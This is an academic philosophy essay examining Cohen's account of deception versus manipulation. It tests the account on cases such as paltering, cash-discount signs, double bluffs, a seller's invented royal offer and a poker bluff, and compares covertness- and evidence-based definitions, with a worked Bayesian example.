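Nobody tells the customer anything in Pill and Scent, but Cohen reaches the same verdict about many people who mislead others by saying true things. In Cohen's view, people deceive only if they communicate a falsehood, and anyone who intentionally causes a false belief by communicating truths is manipulating instead.

On Cohen's account, Mary deceived John when she answered his question about her ex-boyfriend, Valentino, with a true remark about Valentino's illness, because Cohen counts a false implicature as a falsehood. For Cohen, what a statement communicates includes the interpretation that "competent hearers will standardly form" in the context. Competent hearers would take Mary to mean that she had not seen Valentino, so she communicated a falsehood in true words. Cohen's claim therefore concerns people who neither state nor imply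 anything false.

Cohen argues by elimination, using the distinction between the content and the form of judgment. A speaker who communicates only truths supplies no false information, so if the listener still forms a false belief, the listener's judgment must have gone wrong. A speaker who intended this has manipulated the listener. Cohen supports the argument with three cases.

### Too much detail

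Doctors have to tell patients the risks of an operation before getting their consent. Cohen suggests that someone could give so much accurate detail that the listener becomes confused and forms a false belief. The speaker would have told the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth, and Cohen thinks it defies common sense to call that deception.

Suppose a surgeon wants a patient to underestimate the risk of an ear operation in which one patient in twenty loses some hearing. The surgeon gives her a forty-page leaflet with the correct figure on page 31, among two hundred much rarer complications. If she loses track and remembers the risk as one in two hundred, Cohen's description fits well, because the surgeon gave her the right number and she muddled it.

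But she might instead reason that a surgeon would put any serious risk near the front, and conclude that the operation has none. This is a sensible inference about how doctors write leaflets, similar to John's inference from Mary's answer. If the layout conveys that the hearing loss is a minor concern, the surgeon has communicated a falsehood by Cohen's own standard. This would be even clearer if she had asked which risk mattered most and the surgeon had handed her the leaflet in reply.

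The study Cohen cites for this case tested something else. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989), Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber had 51 students predict eight companies' 1980 earnings from reports on the companies. Two months later, other students, who knew the actual earnings, traded assets that paid out the first group's average prediction. To price the assets correctly, the traders had to ignore what they knew. They could not do so fully, and prices settled between the first group's predictions and the true figures.

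When Camerer and colleagues conclude that "more information is not always better", they mean that it can hurt the better-informed person, who misjudges what others think. Nobody in the experiment was confused by too much detail. If anything, the result suggests that a surgeon who overwhelms a patient often does so by accident, by overestimating how much the patient can follow. Such an accident is not deception on Cohen's view or on the traditional definition.

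### A discount or a surcharge

Cohen's next case involves two neighbouring shops. A sign at one says that paying by credit card costs 3% extra. The other shop presents the same pricing as a discount for cash, because its owner expects most people to conclude, wrongly, that this shop is cheaper. Cohen says that this owner exploits a common bias but convinces nobody of a falsehood.

Whether the two shops really give equivalent information depends on their price tags. In *Behavioral Economics Goes to Court* (2017), Zywicki, Manne and Stout point out that a shop has to post a different price for a discount than for a surcharge if customers are to pay the same amounts. Take an item that costs $100 in cash at the shop with the surcharge:

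| Sign | Price tag | Cash price | Card price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 surcharge for cards | $100 | $100 | $103 |
| $3 discount for cash | $103 | $100 | $103 |
| $3 discount for cash | $100 | $97 | $100 |

The shops in the top two rows charge the same, so anyone who thinks the discount shop is cheaper is wrong. But customers who compare the tags will see $103 at the discount shop and $100 at the other, and may well make the opposite mistake of thinking the discount shop is more expensive. If the discount shop leaves its tag at $100, as in the bottom row, customers who think it is cheaper are right.

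Cohen argues that if the discount sign convinced people of a falsehood, the surcharge sign would too, since both give the same information. A US appeals court took a similar view of Florida's ban on card surcharges, calling surcharges and discounts "nothing more than two sides of the same coin". But two statements can give the same information and still imply different things. On Grice's view, "they got married and had a baby" and "they had a baby and got married" state the same two facts, though listeners usually assume the events happened in the order mentioned. If the wedding came first, only the second sentence is misleading. So the discount sign could imply something false even if the surcharge sign doesn't, and Cohen can't rule that out just by showing that they give the same information.

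The evidence that customers would make the mistake Cohen describes is also thin. Cohen cites the economist Richard Thaler's article *Toward a Positive Theory of Consumer Choice* (1980). Zywicki (2018) reprints Thaler's two short paragraphs on the subject in *The Behavioral Economics of Behavioral Law & Economics*. Thaler reported that credit-card lobbyists, who expected Congress to let shops charge card users more, wanted shops to call the difference a cash discount. He suggested that this made sense if customers would see a surcharge as money out of their pockets and a missed discount only as an opportunity cost, a gain they had passed up. Thaler did not test any shoppers, and he does not say in this passage that they would think one shop cheaper than another.

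Zywicki complains that later authors, including Thaler, cited this conjecture as if it were an established fact. Zywicki is a hostile critic of the field, but the reprinted passage supports the complaint.

The conjecture may still be partly right. Thaler, in *Mental Accounting and Consumer Choice*, says that consumers give opportunity costs too little weight, and *Opportunity Cost Neglect* proposes that they often ignore such costs entirely. That could explain why someone who pays $103 by card minds it less in the discount shop. But minding a price less is different from believing it is lower. A customer who never thinks about the missed $3 lacks a true belief about it but doesn't necessarily have a false one.

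### Setting the facts to music

Cohen's last case is an advertisement that gives accurate, unbiased information in a jingle. Cohen says that through "evaluative conditioning", people come to like a product they repeatedly encounter alongside something they already like, such as upbeat music, and that this liking then produces unfounded beliefs about the product. Cohen cites a review of research on conditioning for the first step and an article on drug advertising for the second. The case needs both steps because people can like a product, just as they can enjoy a scented shop, without forming a false belief.

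This is the easiest of the three cases for Cohen, but it adds little to Scent. The tune causes the false belief and the true statements only accompany it, so the advertiser could have sung nonsense with the same result.

The case becomes harder if the music affects how people understand the words. Suppose a television advertisement lists a drug's side effects over a cheerful tune, and viewers conclude that the side effects are mild. The tune may just have put them in a good mood. But a doctor who chuckled while reading out the same list would more or less be telling the patient not to worry. Some viewers may take the tune the same way, as the advertiser's tone of voice.

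### Paltering

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on lying and deception holds that deception, unlike lying, does not require an untruthful statement. It uses the term "paltering" for misleading people with true statements, as Mary did. Another of its examples is Bill Clinton's statement about Monica Lewinsky in a January 1998 television interview: "There is no improper relationship."

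*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) quotes an interview in which Jim Lehrer asked Bill Clinton whether he had had a sexual relationship with Monica Lewinsky. Clinton replied that "there is not a sexual relationship". His answer was true because it was in the present tense and the relationship had ended months earlier, but many viewers took him to be denying that there had ever been one.

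Despite their apparent disagreement, the encyclopedia and Cohen both count Clinton's answer as deception. When someone asks about the past, competent hearers take the reply to be about the past, so Clinton implied something false. The encyclopedia entry says he deceived people without an untruthful statement, while Cohen would say he communicated a falsehood without stating it. The same goes for an example from Rogers and colleagues. A recruiter has found only one suitable candidate, Claire. While negotiating her pay, the recruiter tells her truthfully that more than a hundred people applied and that the ten with the strongest credentials had interviews. Claire will take this to mean that the recruiter could easily hire someone else.

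Rogers and colleagues also ran experiments on paltering in negotiations and found that people who paltered tended to stress that their statements were true, while the people they misled stressed the false impression. (One co-author, Francesca Gino, has been accused of falsifying data in other work. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of her four co-authors say that she collected data for only one pilot study in this paper.) This disagreement between palterers and the people they mislead is a practical problem for Cohen's account, because speakers can almost always insist that they communicated no more than they said.

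### Where does a slanted frame become a false implicature?

Cohen needs a way to settle such disputes. The rule that a statement communicates whatever most people take from it would contradict Cohen's own verdict on the shopkeeper. The shopkeeper expects most people to take the discount sign to mean that the shop is cheaper, so under this rule the sign communicates a falsehood and the shopkeeper deceives them.

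Cohen must therefore reply that competent customers would not draw this conclusion. That would be circular if we called customers incompetent only because we had already decided that the sign was not deceptive. Grice's account of implicature offers a more independent test. Roughly, speakers imply what listeners have to suppose to make sense of a remark as a helpful contribution to the conversation. By this test, Mary, the recruiter and the seller in the earlier house example all imply something false. Valentino's illness answers John's question only if it explains why Mary hasn't seen him. The recruiter has no reason to tell Claire about the other applicants unless they are serious competition. The seller leaves out the six cheaper sales and offers the two expensive ones as a guide to what houses in the street are worth, which makes sense only if those two are typical.

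The discount sign, by contrast, makes sense as information about one shop's prices, whatever the neighbour charges, so it does not imply that the neighbour's prices are higher. Here the test supports Cohen, and applying it does not require judging whether the sign feels deceptive.

But customers who see a discount will assume that people ordinarily pay the price on the tag. Cohen seems right to add that if 95% of customers pay by card, "discount" is the most natural way to put the truth. By the same reasoning, if 95% pay cash, hardly anyone pays the $103 on the tag, and "discount" suggests a saving that customers are not really getting. Whether the sign is deceptive could therefore depend on how most of the shop's customers pay.

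A surcharge can mislead too. Zywicki and colleagues, whose research centre has received money from both card networks and merchants, describe a shop that advertises a mattress for $1,000 while a competitor charges $1,030 with everything included. A customer spends an hour trying mattresses in the first shop, then learns at the till that paying by card costs 6% extra. She has only $22 in cash, so she pays $1,060. The advertised price was true for anyone paying cash, but competent customers would expect to pay that price however they paid. Cohen's shop avoids this problem because its sign is by the entrance.

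Grice's test does not settle every case so well. The encyclopedia entry counts it as deception if an academic books a restaurant table as "Dr." so that the staff will expect a physician, who is typically richer. The title makes sense as part of the academic's name, so it is doubtful that the booking implies anything about medicine. Yet if most people who book tables as "Dr." are physicians, the staff have been told nothing false and have reasoned sensibly, but are still wrong. Cohen's argument by elimination does not allow for this possibility.

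### Pinsk and Minsk

The double bluff is a clearer example, which the encyclopedia takes from a joke that was reputedly Freud's favourite. On a train from Moscow, Trofim asks Pavel where he is going, and Pavel truthfully says Pinsk. Trofim calls him a liar because Pavel said it to make Trofim think he was going to Minsk.

In the joke, Trofim sees through the trick, but suppose he doesn't. Pavel knows that Trofim distrusts him, so he truthfully says "Pinsk", and Trofim concludes that he is going to Minsk. According to the encyclopedia, Pavel has deceived Trofim, and most people would surely agree. But Pavel has neither stated nor implied that he is going to Minsk. Trofim thinks that Pavel is trying to hide the trip to Minsk rather than tell him about it.

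Trofim need not have reasoned badly. If Pavel has lied about every previous journey, it is reasonable to expect another lie. Pavel has given him true but misleading evidence, from which even a careful person can reach a false conclusion. So when a speaker communicates only truths and the listener still comes to believe something false, the listener's judgment may have been sound.

Cohen discusses people who have lived through something so improbable that nobody will believe an exact account of it. Such a person could give the exact account in order to be disbelieved, and Cohen thinks that most such cases are manipulation. In a footnote, the only place double bluffs are mentioned, Cohen compares these cases to double bluffs and says that some double bluffs are deceptions, while other cases with the same structure are merely manipulations. Cohen does not say what distinguishes the deceptions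 from the manipulations.

This footnote concession is important because if even one double bluff deceives without communicating a falsehood, deception does not require a falsehood. Cohen could reply that deceptive double bluffs do communicate a falsehood. Pavel may have said the opposite of what he means so regularly that both men now treat "Pinsk" as a code for Minsk. Irony works in a similar way. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a thief asked about missing money says "Yeah, right, of course I did" in an ironic tone. The words are true, but everyone understands them as a denial, so the thief has communicated a falsehood. But this reply does not cover the ordinary double bluff, in which Trofim and Pavel have no such understanding.

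Cohen would therefore have to deny that Pavel deceives Trofim, or give up the claim that deception requires a falsehood. Giving up the claim seems more reasonable. Mahon's definition counts the case as deception, since Trofim bases his false belief on evidence that Pavel brought about, namely Pavel's answer. But by the same definition, the surgeon deceives a patient who misremembers a figure from the leaflet, and the shopkeeper deceives customers who misread the discount sign. The evidence condition excludes brain surgery but not these cases, which Cohen wants to call manipulation.

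## When a falsehood is told and believed, has the listener always been convinced of it?

Cohen holds that deceiving someone requires communicating a falsehood, but that communicating one is not enough. A speaker can tell a listener something false, and the listener can come to believe it just as the speaker planned, without the speaker having deceived anyone. On this view, we can't separate deception from manipulation just by checking whether a person who intentionally caused a false belief did so by communicating a falsehood.

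### An offer from a king

In Cohen's abstract case, A tells B a falsehood, p, which B finds too implausible to believe. But B also thinks that saying p would be unreasonably risky for A if p were false, and does not think A is bold enough to take that risk. This outweighs the implausibility, and B comes to believe p. A foresaw and intended all of this.

The house seller who invented a king's offer did the same thing, counting on the buyer to think that nobody would dare to make up such an offer in front of a lawyer. Under the causing definition, the seller deceived the buyer. In Cohen's view, the seller only manipulated the buyer, because the buyer never believed the seller's assertion. The seller used the falsehood to make the buyer misjudge how bold the seller was.

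This verdict rests on Cohen's direct-cause condition, which spells out "convince" in the convincing definition. Cohen says that in deception the falsehood communicated must be the direct cause of the false belief, meaning that the listener takes the falsehood to justify the belief. If we ask the buyer who believed in the surveyor's valuation how he knows there was one, he will say that the seller told him. If we ask the other buyer how he knows about the king, he will talk about the lawyer.

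In a footnote, Cohen compares the condition to a lesson from Gettier cases, which are counterexamples to the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Edmund Gettier published two of them in 1963. In a standard example, someone sees that a station clock reads ten past four and correctly concludes that it is ten past four, but the clock stopped at that time yesterday. Her belief is true and justified, but most philosophers deny that she knows the time, since she is right by luck. One diagnosis is that the truth played no part in justifying her belief. Cohen suggests an "inverse Gettier condition" for deception, which requires that the falsehood be what justifies the false belief.

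The comparison is weaker than it looks. The woman at the station is right by luck, but the king's offer does not work by luck, because the seller who invented the king predicted the buyer's whole train of thought. A closer parallel to her case would be a seller who lies about a surveyor and is not believed. The buyer storms out, hits his head on the door frame and wakes up sure that the surveyor exists. It would be odd to say that this seller deceived him, even though the seller wanted him to believe this and his lie led to the belief.

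Cohen also calls an unbelievable falsehood a relative of the "bald-faced lie". In standard bald-faced lies, Krstić (2021) explains, the liar thinks everyone involved already knows the statement is false. For example, a woman catches her husband with betting tickets from that afternoon's races, and he tells her he has not been gambling, though he can hardly expect her to believe him.

Some lies of this kind may well manipulate without deceiving. Krstić (2024), in *Bald-faced lying to institutions*, argues that people who tell genuine bald-faced lies to institutions intend to manipulate the institution, not to deceive anyone. In an example of Carson's, a student denies cheating to a dean who knows he cheated but never punishes anyone without a confession. The student's plan works whether or not the dean believes him. The seller's plan differs because it works only if the buyer, who does not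 already know that there was no king, comes to believe there was one.

### "They wouldn't say it if it weren't true"

The strongest reason to doubt Cohen's verdict is that people routinely believe each other on this basis. A patient believes a surgeon partly because surgeons who invent diagnoses lose their licences. An employer believes that an applicant has a degree because the applicant knows the claim is easy to check.

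Suppose a company's prospectus reports profits that an investor at first finds unbelievable. She then reflects that directors go to prison for falsifying a prospectus, decides that the figures must be right, and buys shares. The directors made the figures up and counted on investors to reason this way. If the direct-cause condition is correct, they did not deceive her. That is very hard to accept, because inventing profits in a prospectus is plainly fraud. The "big lie" in propaganda is supposed to work similarly, with people believing an outrageous claim because they cannot imagine anyone having the nerve to invent it.

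Cohen says that the listener in such a case goes wrong through "self-thwarting reflection", and that this kind of faulty judgment is the mark of manipulation. But the investor may have reasoned well. Very few directors would risk prison over a prospectus, and she was unlucky to meet some who would. Cohen distinguishes the form of judgment from its content. On that distinction, her judgment worked normally but the directors gave her bad information, which is how Cohen describes deception. She did misjudge how bold the directors were, but only by reaching a false conclusion about them, and anyone who believes a liar makes a similar mistake about the liar's honesty.

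### Taking someone's word

Cohen could reply that believing a speaker is different from working something out from the fact that they spoke. In an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, you are sure that a man wants to deceive you about when a train leaves, so he will say the opposite of what he thinks. You are also sure that he has got the time wrong, so you conclude that what he tells you will be true. You believe what he says because he said it, but you could say that you believe *him* only as a joke.

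Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, argues that believing the speaker is central to how people learn from what others tell them. In telling you something, a speaker freely takes responsibility for its truth, and Moran thinks this gives you a reason to believe it that is different in kind from ordinary evidence. Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, similarly argues that speakers can present you with evidence whether you like it or not, but that telling you something shifts part of the responsibility onto them. Paul Faulkner makes a related distinction between two kinds of trust, one in which you only predict that someone will do what you need, and another in which you expect them to do it because they can see that you are depending on them.

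*The Exchange of Words*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a later book by Moran, gives an everyday example. Sang-Hee says that the store closes early tonight, and her listener believes her and changes plans. Cohen could say that convincing people of something means getting them to take your word for it, as Sang-Hee does. The buyer instead treats the seller's announcement about the king as behaviour that needs explaining, as a tracker treats footprints, and doesn't take the seller's word for it.

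This also lets Cohen say that the patient takes the surgeon's word, and that the thought about licences only settles any doubts about whether to trust it. Moran's account allows for this, since circumstances can affect how good a reason someone's assurance provides.

The same could be true of the buyer, which is a problem for Cohen. The lawyer's presence may just have settled the buyer's doubts, as the licence settled the patient's. The listener in Anscombe's example knows that the speaker is insincere, whereas the buyer ends up thinking that the seller is honest. He might naturally think, "It sounds mad, but he must be telling the truth," and it is hard to see how he could think this and still not believe the seller.

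The two kinds of reason also often occur together in practice. A guarantee on a washing machine is reassuring partly because guaranteeing a bad one would be expensive. Likewise, a speaker who takes responsibility for a statement usually has something to lose if it is false. Moran can still separate the responsibility from the penalty, since people who are certain that nobody will catch them also take responsibility for what they say. But many listeners could not say whether the responsibility or the penalty persuaded them, and it would be strange if the answer determined whether a fraudster had deceived them.

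Even if Cohen could draw the line clearly, it would exclude too much. Cohen agrees that a person packing a suitcase deceives the thief who sees it and infers that the house will be empty. The thief takes nobody's word for this, so a rule that people can deceive only by getting others to take their word would exclude his case. If the packer can deceive the thief by giving him a misleading sign to reason from, the seller can deceive in the same way by telling a wild story in front of a lawyer.

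Cohen might say that the packing conveys exactly what the thief comes to believe, that the owner is going on a journey. But the seller's announcement also conveys exactly what the buyer comes to believe. And in 2023 Cohen described double bluffing as "distinctively manipulative deceit", although its victims also reason from the fact that someone said something instead of taking the speaker's word. It would be simpler to say that the seller deceived the buyer manipulatively. Mahon's evidence condition supports this, because the buyer based his belief on evidence that the seller brought about.

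### Changing a story so that people will believe it

Cohen also thinks that people can convince others, in the full sense of the word, of a falsehood without deceiving them. This can happen when someone, like many characters in action films, has lived through events so improbable that no reasonable person would believe an exact account of them.

Suppose a woman's boat sinks at night and a hot-air balloon rescues her. The pilot turns out to be her long-lost brother. If she tells her friends exactly what happened, they will assume she invented everything, including the shipwreck. So she says a fishing boat picked her up. They now believe, correctly, that she was shipwrecked and rescued and, falsely, that there was a fishing boat.

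According to Cohen, she has not deceived them if two conditions hold:

- she knows that if she told the truth about the details, her listeners would end up with false beliefs about the story as a whole; and
- she has good grounds for judging that these listeners care about the story as a whole and not about the details.

The second condition would fail if she were talking to an insurer investigating the rescue, or to her mother, who would certainly want to know about the brother.

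Cohen reasons that her friends will form some false belief whatever she says, and she chooses the one that misleads them least. Intending to cause a false belief and intending to mislead normally go together, but here she intends only the first. Cohen thinks that only an intention to mislead makes someone a deceiver, and that nobody can deceive people while trying to mislead them as little as possible.

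The convincing definition is therefore also too broad, since the woman intentionally convinces her friends of a falsehood. Cohen's final definition of deception is "intentionally misleading through convincing others of falsehoods". "Misleading" has to mean something like leaving people with a worse picture of what they wanted to know about, because its usual meaning of causing a false belief would add nothing to the definition.

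A simpler description of the case is that she deceived her friends about the fishing boat but not about the shipwreck. A storyteller can deceive people about one thing and not another, just as a surgeon can deceive a patient about an operation without deceiving him about vampires. If the friends found out, they might well complain that she had told them it was a fishing boat. "You would never have believed me" would be a good answer, but it sounds more like a justification for deceiving them than a denial that she did.

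She could also have said only that someone picked her up. Cohen rules this out by stipulating that the only alternative to one false belief is another, but few real storytellers are in that position.

Cohen's view seems more plausible in cases of teaching. Suppose a teacher tells a class of seven-year-olds that the Earth goes round the Sun in a circle. The orbit is a slight ellipse, but explaining that would leave them more confused, and hardly anyone would say that the teacher deceived them. However, someone who holds the causing definition can say that the children came to believe something roughly true, as people do when they are told at 3:02 that it is three o'clock. In the example of the fishing boat and the hot-air balloon, the false belief is not even roughly true.

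### The War Cabinet minutes

Cohen's other example is real and comes from Robert Gittings's book *The Nature of Biography* (1978). During the Second World War, an assistant secretary in the British War Cabinet had to produce its minutes. The testimony Cohen quotes describes the ministers' discussions as incoherent, illogical and often inconclusive. The secretary took notes and then rewrote them completely, recording what he judged people had meant instead of what they had said. One general, for example, had so little patience for words that he regularly named the wrong country, such as China instead of Russia. People later praised the minutes for coming about as near the truth as anything could.

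Cohen says the secretary had to introduce some untruths for the sake of veracity. But the secretary probably didn't convince anyone of a falsehood. People who read minutes do not expect a transcript. A minister who reads that the general wanted to send supplies to Russia learns what the general wanted, and probably forms no belief about which country he named. The causing definition does not count this as deception either, so the case gives no reason to add Cohen's two conditions.

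The inconclusive discussions are more worrying than the general's slips. If the secretary had recorded one as a firm decision, he would have misled readers about what was decided, which is what they read minutes to find out. Cohen's second condition handles this case well, because the altered details would then matter. But the causing definition would also count it as deception if the secretary had done it knowingly.

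### Does the definition come before the ethics?

Cohen also concludes from these cases that "deception" is partly a moral concept. Whether the shipwrecked woman deceives her friends depends on what they want from the conversation. She can only find this out by paying attention to their concerns, and Cohen regards failing to do so as a moral failure. Cohen says this gives the concept some "thickness". Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" and "brave" do.

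Many philosophers of deception instead define deception before asking whether it is wrong. Chisholm and Feehan, in a passage Cohen quotes from *The Intent to Deceive* (1977), say at the start that they are not concerned with moral questions. Carson, whom Cohen also quotes, says that conceptual questions about lying and deception are "prior to" questions about their moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on lying and deception also separates questions of definition from moral ones. On this approach, we first decide whether the woman deceived her friends about the boat, and then ask whether she was right to do so.

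Cohen's argument does not show that this order is wrong. What the friends care about is an ordinary fact about them, and a person can notice it without having good morals. A con artist has to know exactly which details matter to the victim, and often knows this better than the victim's friends do. So even if we accept both of Cohen's conditions, they make deception depend on the listeners' interests, not on ethics.

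Cohen's 2023 paper describes a common view that people deceive only where "truth is warranted", meaning that others are entitled to expect the truth and an untruth breaches their trust. Cohen argues that others are not generally entitled to the truth about a speaker's intentions, because an obligation to reveal them would violate people's privacy and dignity.

This assumes that a duty to respect privacy limits what counts as deception, and not just which deceptions are wrong. But people can deceive others to protect their own privacy. For example, a woman in early pregnancy might pour her wine into a plant pot so that her friends will not guess. She has every right to keep the news to herself, but she still deceives them about whether she is drinking. Cohen could accept this, because the woman does more than stay silent about her intentions.

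Carson's own account also involves some ethics. Carson says that withholding information can be deception if there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation to provide it, which is why the silent tax adviser counts as a deceiver. A professional obligation sounds like a moral matter, but it could be relevant because clients know about it and so take an adviser's silence as a sign that there is nothing to mention. If they had never heard of the obligation, they would have less reason to infer anything from the silence.

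Animals are another difficulty for the moral view. Western hog-nosed snakes play dead to deter predators, and *Deception and Self-Deception* (Krstić 2025) offers a single account of deception that covers both these snakes and human liars. But a snake has no duty to be sensitive to a hawk's concerns. Cohen could answer that the 2018 paper is only about communication between people, and that "deceive" has a looser meaning when applied to snakes.

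Building morality into the definition of deception would also make it harder to find out how bad deception is. If an act stops being deception when the speaker is attentive and considerate enough, the claim that deception is wrong unless justified becomes easier to defend but less informative. Cohen argues that deception is usually worse than manipulation, but part of that difference could arise because the definition already excludes some of the most innocent cases.

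## Do evidence, concealment or function draw the line better?

Cohen's account has trouble with the planted handkerchief and the double bluff because it requires deceivers to communicate a falsehood. In their replies to Cohen, Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville suggest asking whether the influence is covert, and Don Fallis suggests looking at the victim's evidence. Krstić now thinks the test should be the function of the behaviour.

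### Bluffing someone who knows the odds

According to Cohen, a deceiver gives people false information, while a manipulator makes them judge badly. Krstić and Saville (2019), in *Deception (Under Uncertainty) as a Kind of Manipulation*, reject both claims. They argue that deceiving someone who is uncertain need not add a false premise to their reasoning, and that some manipulators use their victims' reasoning without interfering with it.

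An invented poker game shows how both claims could be true. Dora gets a strong hand half the time. She bets on all of her strong hands and half of her weak ones. Colin has played against her for years and knows this. In a hundred hands she will bet on about 50 strong ones and 25 weak ones, so whenever she bets, he correctly puts the probability of a strong hand at 50 out of 75, or two-thirds. Tonight she bets on a weak hand. Her bet raises Colin's estimate that she has a strong hand from one-half to two-thirds and, given how much it would cost him to stay in, he sensibly folds.

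When Dora bluffed Colin, she counted on him to work out the odds correctly and did not confuse or distract him. Everything he relied on was true, and he could not have reasoned better. Most people would still call a successful bluff a deception, even though the rules of poker allow it.

Cohen could reply that a bet conveys "I have a strong hand" in the extended sense in which packing a suitcase conveys "I am going on a journey". If so, Dora did communicate a falsehood. But Colin knows that a third of her bets are bluffs, so for him the bet only makes a strong hand more likely. If that is enough to convey a proposition, then all evidence conveys one, and Cohen's account becomes an account based on evidence.

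The bluff is also a problem for the causing definition. Colin never quite believes that Dora has a strong hand, but he thinks it more likely than before. Dora made his credence, or degree of confidence, less accurate without clearly giving him a false belief. Krstić now counts moving someone "further away from the truth" as misleading them, which covers this case. A defender of the causing definition has to say either that Colin was not deceived or that a credence of two-thirds amounts to belief. It seems better to widen the definition a little, so that making someone more confident of a falsehood can be deception.

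### Covert manipulation

Krstić and Saville conclude that deception under uncertainty must consist of covert manipulation. In a passage that Cohen quotes in the 2023 paper, they write that "purposeful covert manipulations constitute deception", while those that are not covert are only manipulations. They were developing a hint from a 2018 footnote, in which Cohen favoured treating deception as a kind of manipulation but did not pursue the idea because nothing in the argument depended on it.

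For deception to be covert, the victim must be unable to tell what the deceiver is doing on this occasion, but may still know that the deceiver intends to mislead them. Everyone at a poker table knows that the others will try to mislead them, and Colin even knows how often Dora does it. But as Krstić has pointed out elsewhere, general distrust does not protect poker players, because someone who expects a bluff can fall for a double bluff.

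On this reading, the account works well for Ben, who asked a neurosurgeon to make him believe in vampires. The surgeon hid nothing, so there was no covert manipulation and no deception. The account works less well if the surgeon operates without telling Ben. The operation is then certainly covert, and if it also counts as manipulation, the surgeon has deceived Ben about vampires on this account. It seems strange that this depends on whether Ben consented, because the same electrode produced the belief either way.

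Concealment also changes whether Cohen's blue pill counts as deception. Cohen says the company manipulates its customers and hides its motive for choosing blue. This makes the pill a case of covert manipulation, so the company deceives its customers on the view Cohen quotes. The same goes for the seller who makes a house smell of pine.

Suppose the company printed its motive on the box: "We chose blue because people tend to assume that blue tranquilizers are stronger. Ours are not." Some customers might read this and still vaguely believe that the pills are stronger. The covertness account explains why it would be hard to accuse the company of deceiving them. But the notice also states that the pills are no stronger, which is evidence against the false belief. If the notice gave only the company's motive, the case would be less clear, so openness alone may not make the difference.

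A more serious problem is that people can covertly manipulate others without misleading them. A bar might turn up the heating to make customers thirsty and sell more drinks. The customers don't notice, but they are right about being thirsty and about what the drinks cost. Taken literally, the sentence that Cohen quotes implies that the bar deceives them. Krstić and Saville could avoid this by adding that the manipulation must mislead the victim, and they may well have meant this all along. But secret surgery would still count as deception under their account, which would also still depend on the notion of manipulation, and philosophers have found that at least as hard to define as deception. Cohen replied in 2023 that deception does not always involve manipulation.

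### What makes a colour evidence?

Fallis accepts more of Cohen's view than Krstić and Saville do. In *Deceiving versus manipulating* (2024), Fallis agrees that people can intentionally cause false beliefs without deceiving anyone, but argues that Cohen's definition draws the line in the wrong place because it excludes clear cases of deception. Fallis argues that a definition in terms of evidence draws the line correctly.

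The planted handkerchief shows why evidence is a promising way to draw the line. The handkerchief is evidence that B was at the scene, and it is misleading because B was not there.

Mahon's evidence condition already requires the victim to base the false belief on evidence that the deceiver brought about. But it does not require that evidence to be misleading, so the surgeon with the forty-page leaflet counts as deceiving a patient who misremembers a correct figure. A stricter condition would require the evidence to support the false belief. The leaflet's figure supports the truth, so under this condition the surgeon has manipulated the patient without deceiving her.

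Philosophers often say that something is evidence for a claim if it makes the claim more probable. We can apply this to the blue pill with invented figures. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a company's tranquilizer is stronger than its rival's, and then learns that the company's pill is blue. How confident should she now be that it is stronger?

The answer depends on how common blue is among strong and weak tranquilizers. Suppose there are 1,000 tranquilizers, 300 strong and 700 weak.

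| | Strong and blue | Weak and blue | All blue | Probability that a blue one is strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each kind are blue | 150 | 350 | 500 | 150/500 = 0.30 |
| 80% of strong and 40% of weak ones are blue | 240 | 280 | 520 | 240/520 ≈ 0.46 |

In the first row, learning the colour should not change her mind at all. In the second row it should raise her figure to about 0.46. The same calculation, written as Bayes' theorem, is:

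P(strong | blue) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 0.46

Only the ratio between the two percentages matters. If 20% of strong tranquilizers and 10% of weak ones were blue, the answer would be the same, because blue would still be twice as common among the strong ones.

Cohen's example is most naturally read as the first row. Blue makes people think of calm, but it is no more common among strong tranquilizers than among weak ones. A customer who becomes more confident that the pill is strong is responding to an association, and the company has manipulated her without giving her misleading evidence. In the second row, blue is a sign of strength. If the company makes a weak pill blue so that customers will infer that it is strong, it deceives them much as Kant's packer deceives the thief. On this account, the company in Cohen's version does not deceive the customer because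 the colour is not evidence of strength, and it doesn't matter whether a colour can express a proposition.

### Evidence from whose point of view?

The calculation used the actual frequency of blue pills, but actual frequencies will not work for deception in general. Consider a swindler who tells every customer that the watch he is selling is gold, whether it is gold or brass. Going by frequencies, his statement provides no evidence that the watch is gold, since he says the same thing about both kinds. But a tourist who believes him and buys a brass watch has obviously been deceived.

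The statement is evidence from the tourist's point of view because he thinks sellers are more likely to call a watch gold if it is gold. Krstić describes a similar account by Jonathan Birch, a philosopher who studies animals. In that account, a deceptive signal makes something false more probable from the receiver's point of view, as part of a strategy for exploiting the receiver.

The account should go by what the victim actually thinks a sign indicates, however silly that belief is. Suppose a fortune-teller arranges tea leaves in the shape of a ship so that a superstitious client will expect a sea voyage. The client has no good reason to trust tea leaves, but the fortune-teller has clearly deceived the client about the voyage. One might want to require that the victim's background beliefs be reasonable, since the tourist has some reason to trust shopkeepers, while a customer has little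 reason to think that manufacturers save blue for their strongest pills. But that requirement would wrongly excuse the fortune-teller.

By this test, the company deceives customers who take the pill's blue colour as a sign of strength, even if they are wrong to do so, but only manipulates those who overrate the pill because the colour soothes them.

It could even do both to the same person. Suppose the colour should raise a customer's confidence from 0.3 to 0.46, as in the second row, but actually raises it to 0.7. Evidence explains the increase to 0.46, and something like the charm of the colour explains the rest. At 0.46 she would still have thought the pill was probably not stronger, so the evidence alone would not have given her the false belief.

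Someone can be deceived by evidence that does not justify their belief. A strict evidence theorist might deny this and say that the customer was not deceived, but as a general rule this would wrongly exclude ridiculous lies. A listener who becomes certain of something because of such a lie has been deceived, even if the lie raised its probability only from 0.01 to 0.02. Wehofsits has a better rule, which allows deceivers to use evidence they believe to be fake or merely "insufficient". The customer's case then depends on whether she based her belief on the colour as a sign of strength. If she did, the company deceived her, even though she also overreacted. The answer will sometimes be a matter of degree, because a person's belief can rest on a particular reason to a greater or lesser extent.

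### Misleading people online

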